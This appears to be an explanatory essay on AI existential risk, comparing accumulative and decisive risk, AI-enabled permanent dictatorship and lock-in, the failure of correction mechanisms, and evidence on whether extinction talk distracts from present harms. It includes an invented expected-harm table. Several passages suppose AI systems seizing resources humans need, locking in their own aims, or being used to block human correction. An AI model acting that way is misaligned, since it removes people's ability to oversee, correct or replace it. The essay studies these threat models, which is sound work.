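In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that social harms could become existential. Many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, the danger of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources that people need to live.

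Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed to pay for a universal basic income. The richest 0.1% of people own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust official information cannot coordinate a response. Governments are too occupied with domestic crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

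Toby Ord takes the opposing view in *The Precipice*. He treats an existential catastrophe as the moment when humanity fails, and in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a series of setbacks that together do great damage.

This dispute is partly about words, since Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a triggering event, and Ord could call the moment when recovery became impossible the decisive one. But the two views suggest different precautions. Somebody worried about a decisive event would concentrate on the few laboratories that might build a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh wants precautions there too, with international monitoring and emergency plans, but she would add a network of regulators who watch different parts of society and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks.

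The weakest step in her scenario is from a terrible war to permanent collapse. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, and international science and trade helped to produce and distribute vaccines. Connections between countries can speed up recovery as well as collapse, so a scenario of this kind also needs a reason why recovery would fail.

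### How a dictatorship could become permanent

It is easier to explain how a dictatorship could be permanent than how a collapse could, because a dictator would actively try to prevent recovery. Before modern AI existed, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined the possibility of a permanent dictatorship in *The totalitarian threat*. He asked why totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, have been so short-lived. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the leaders who succeeded Stalin and Mao were less committed to total control. People under totalitarian rule could also compare their lives with better ones in free countries.

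A totalitarian regime would have to overcome these problems to be stable. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, summarises the conditions that Caplan thought would help: no rival governments, better surveillance, technology to control behaviour, and leaders who live longer. AI could contribute to several of them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI system would not die as a dictator does, so it could keep a regime in power past the point when a leader's death has usually given reformers a chance.

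In an Econlib (2008) post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. That is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and it is not specific to AI. His reasoning is more useful than the number because it implies that keeping countries independent is one of the best protections against permanent dictatorship.

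Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave a more technical account in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors interpret the founders' aims differently. AI could remove that source of change in several steps:

- The founders record their aims digitally, in many copies. If some copies become damaged, the system repairs them from the others.
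- AI systems apply those aims to new situations. If a case is unclear, they consult preserved copies of the original systems, or even digital copies of human minds.
- Other AI systems check for any drift away from the original aims, and replace the systems that have drifted.
- The institution controls enough of the world that nobody outside it can overthrow it.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could feasibly pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely. Their argument requires AI that reliably pursues the aims its builders intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If the builders failed, the AI's own aims might become locked in instead.

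The first step is the best supported, because error correction is a proven way to preserve data. It is much less certain that an institution could apply unchanged aims to circumstances its founders never imagined. The last step is mainly political, and it is the one Caplan's independent countries would obstruct.

Other writers who take lock-in seriously are also cautious about it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the developments that could fix humanity's course, but its author is not very confident that they will happen. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

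### Concentrated power and the failure of correction

Sienicki and Sienicki respond to such arguments by saying that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either one has to explain how the power would do harm and why nothing would correct it. Possible corrections include court rulings, elections, officials who refuse orders, rival states, and replacing the AI system that the rulers depend on.

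They express the total chance of an existential outcome as

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + r

where p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if that catastrophe happens. The last term, r, is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

As an invented example, suppose the catastrophe is an AI-enabled seizure of power, with a 10% chance of happening. If people had a 90% chance of eventually reversing it, the chance of a permanent dictatorship by this route would be 1%. If machine soldiers and surveillance cut the chance of reversal to 50%, the chance of a permanent dictatorship would rise to 5%, even though a seizure of power would be no more likely. Leaving out r would make the total too low, because people might lose their influence without any single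 event that looked like a disaster.

It is fair to demand this of Caplan and of Finnveden and colleagues, and they partly meet the demand. They mostly explain why the usual corrections might stop working under assumed conditions, but there is no evidence yet about how often those conditions would arise.

Permanence would also be hard to recognise. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. People living under a sixty-year-old dictatorship could not tell from its age whether it would ever fall. Researchers could still study whether the means of correction were disappearing by checking whether courts can stop an AI system and officials can replace its supplier, and whether either has ever done so.

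### Social harms as risk factors

A social harm could increase the chance of extinction without being existential itself. Ord calls this an existential risk factor, and his leading example is war between great powers. He measures a factor's contribution by comparing the current total risk with the risk if the factor were absent. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 5% now and 4% in a world with no prospect of great-power war, that prospect would contribute one percentage point. This would be true even if no war could kill everybody, because war might lead to an engineered pandemic or a reckless race to build AI.

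Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same idea to AI's effects on society. Autonomous weapons could make war more likely because leaders would no longer have to explain the deaths of their own soldiers. Companies that compete to automate work may also spend less on making their systems safe. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on the facts, and therefore on what to do about a dangerous system. Weakened democracies would be easier to turn into permanent dictatorships. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people who want to prevent extinction should not work only on the technical problem of controlling AI.

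Unemployment could weaken oversight too. A government that lost most of its income-tax revenue and relied on taxing AI companies might hesitate to delay a profitable product, much as an oil state hesitates to shut down its wells.

Each of these links is plausible, but nobody has measured how much any of them adds to the risk of extinction, and some may reduce it. Mass unemployment could create a backlash that slows AI development and gives researchers more time to make AI controllable. The study of European elections found that voters exposed to robots moved towards nationalist parties, but it does not show that such voting leads to war or to careless use of AI.

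Some precautions reduce one danger but increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments trying to prevent AI-assisted terrorism might restrict AI to a trusted few and expand surveillance, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. Caplan made a broader version of this argument in his Econlib post. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday could be used to justify a world government, which would remove the rival countries he considered important.

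### Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harm

Some critics think the comparison with extinction is harmful. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in *Undark* suggests that the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction because warning about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with the harm their products already do.

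The claim that attention to one risk reduces attention to the other is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes, including job losses, which were classed as an immediate risk.

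The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used it. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm:

| Effect of the existential headlines on views of immediate risks | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, Study 1 | Rose by 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
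| Their impact if they occurred, Study 2 | Fell by 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
| Their impact if they occurred, Study 3 | No significant change |
| Their likelihood, Study 3 | No significant change |

Of these results, only Study 2's gives much support to the distraction argument. Study 3 was larger, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and did not replicate that result. Its participants also considered the immediate risks more likely than the existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

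This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop caring about jobs or misinformation. It is weaker evidence against the critics' main fear, that concern about extinction will divert legislators' time and funders' money from other risks. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a parliament or foundation can address both with limited time or money. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, not budgets, laws or months of news coverage. Testing the rest of the argument would require records of how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent concern.

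### An expected-harm example

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. It lets us compare a likely, moderate harm with an unlikely, enormous one. The probabilities and harms in this example are invented.

We define one unit of harm as everything a billion people would lose by dying. Extinction would therefore cause 8 units of harm to the eight billion people alive today. We assume it would also prevent 100 billion future lives, or roughly 750 years of births at the current rate. We also assume that a long period of mass unemployment would reduce the value of remaining life by an average of 5% for everyone alive, that a dictatorship that eventually falls would reduce it by 20% for a billion people, and that a permanent world dictatorship would halve it for everybody. For simplicity, we assume that the two temporary harms do not affect later generations.

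| Outcome | Probability | Harm to people alive now | Harm to later generations | Expected harm, people alive now | Expected harm, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment, then recovery | 30% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Dictatorship that falls | 9% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 1% | 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Human extinction | 1% | 8 | 100 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

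If only people alive today count, mass unemployment has the highest expected harm. It is a twentieth as bad as extinction but thirty times as likely, so its expected harm is 1.5 times as large. If later generations also count, extinction ranks first, with nine times the expected harm of unemployment, and permanent dictatorship ranks second.

Some philosophers hold a view between these two. They think that never being born harms nobody, but that people can be harmed by the conditions they are born into. Extinction then has an expected harm of 0.08, as in the calculation for people alive now. The expected harm of permanent dictatorship stays at 0.54, because it would harm every generation that lived under it. On this view, permanent dictatorship has the highest expected harm, followed by unemployment and then extinction.

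The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, its expected harm would be about 0.11 even with later generations included, slightly less than unemployment's 0.12. Permanent dictatorship would then come first, and somebody could care a great deal about future people and still rank unemployment above extinction. But if humanity's future held ten trillion lives instead of 100 billion, the same 0.1% chance would give extinction an expected harm of about 10, far more than unemployment's. When a guess about the distant future can outweigh every other number, the result should not settle a policy on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that the quality of the evidence and the other uses of the same effort still matter.

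Treating unemployment as a risk factor changes its score too. If mass unemployment has a 30% chance of happening and makes a permanent dictatorship two percentage points more likely, it accounts for 0.6 points of the 1% chance of permanent dictatorship. Preventing it would avoid 0.12 units of direct harm and another 0.32 units of harm from dictatorship. That makes unemployment almost four times as important as it looks in the table, though still less important than extinction if everyone counts.

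### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, though nobody can settle them yet. Researchers disagree about how likely extinction is, whether people could still overthrow a government that no longer needed them, and whether unemployment would make war or careless deployment more likely. Evidence could change these views. For example, if AI systems reliably refused illegal orders in realistic tests, people who fear permanent dictatorship would have a reason to worry less, regardless of how much they value future generations.

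Even if everybody agreed on the probabilities, people would still disagree about whether preventing future people from existing is a harm and how bad life under permanent control would be. The example assumed that permanent control would destroy half the value of a life. Somebody who thinks such a life would be worse than never being born would consider permanent dictatorship a worse risk than extinction at the same probability.

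People's values divide them most clearly over a future in which AI systems run the world, nobody is poor or afraid, and people can never take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as existential only if the loss of influence drastically limits humanity's future, and they accept that deciding this requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Such a future might seem good to someone who cares mainly about welfare and disastrous to someone who cares about self-government.

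Which risks to work on also depends on how easily each can be reduced, as well as how severe it is. Two people who agree that extinction would be far worse could still disagree about whether an extra million dollars would do more good in research on controlling AI or in a programme to keep courts independent. The answer depends on what each would achieve with the money and how much funding it already receives.
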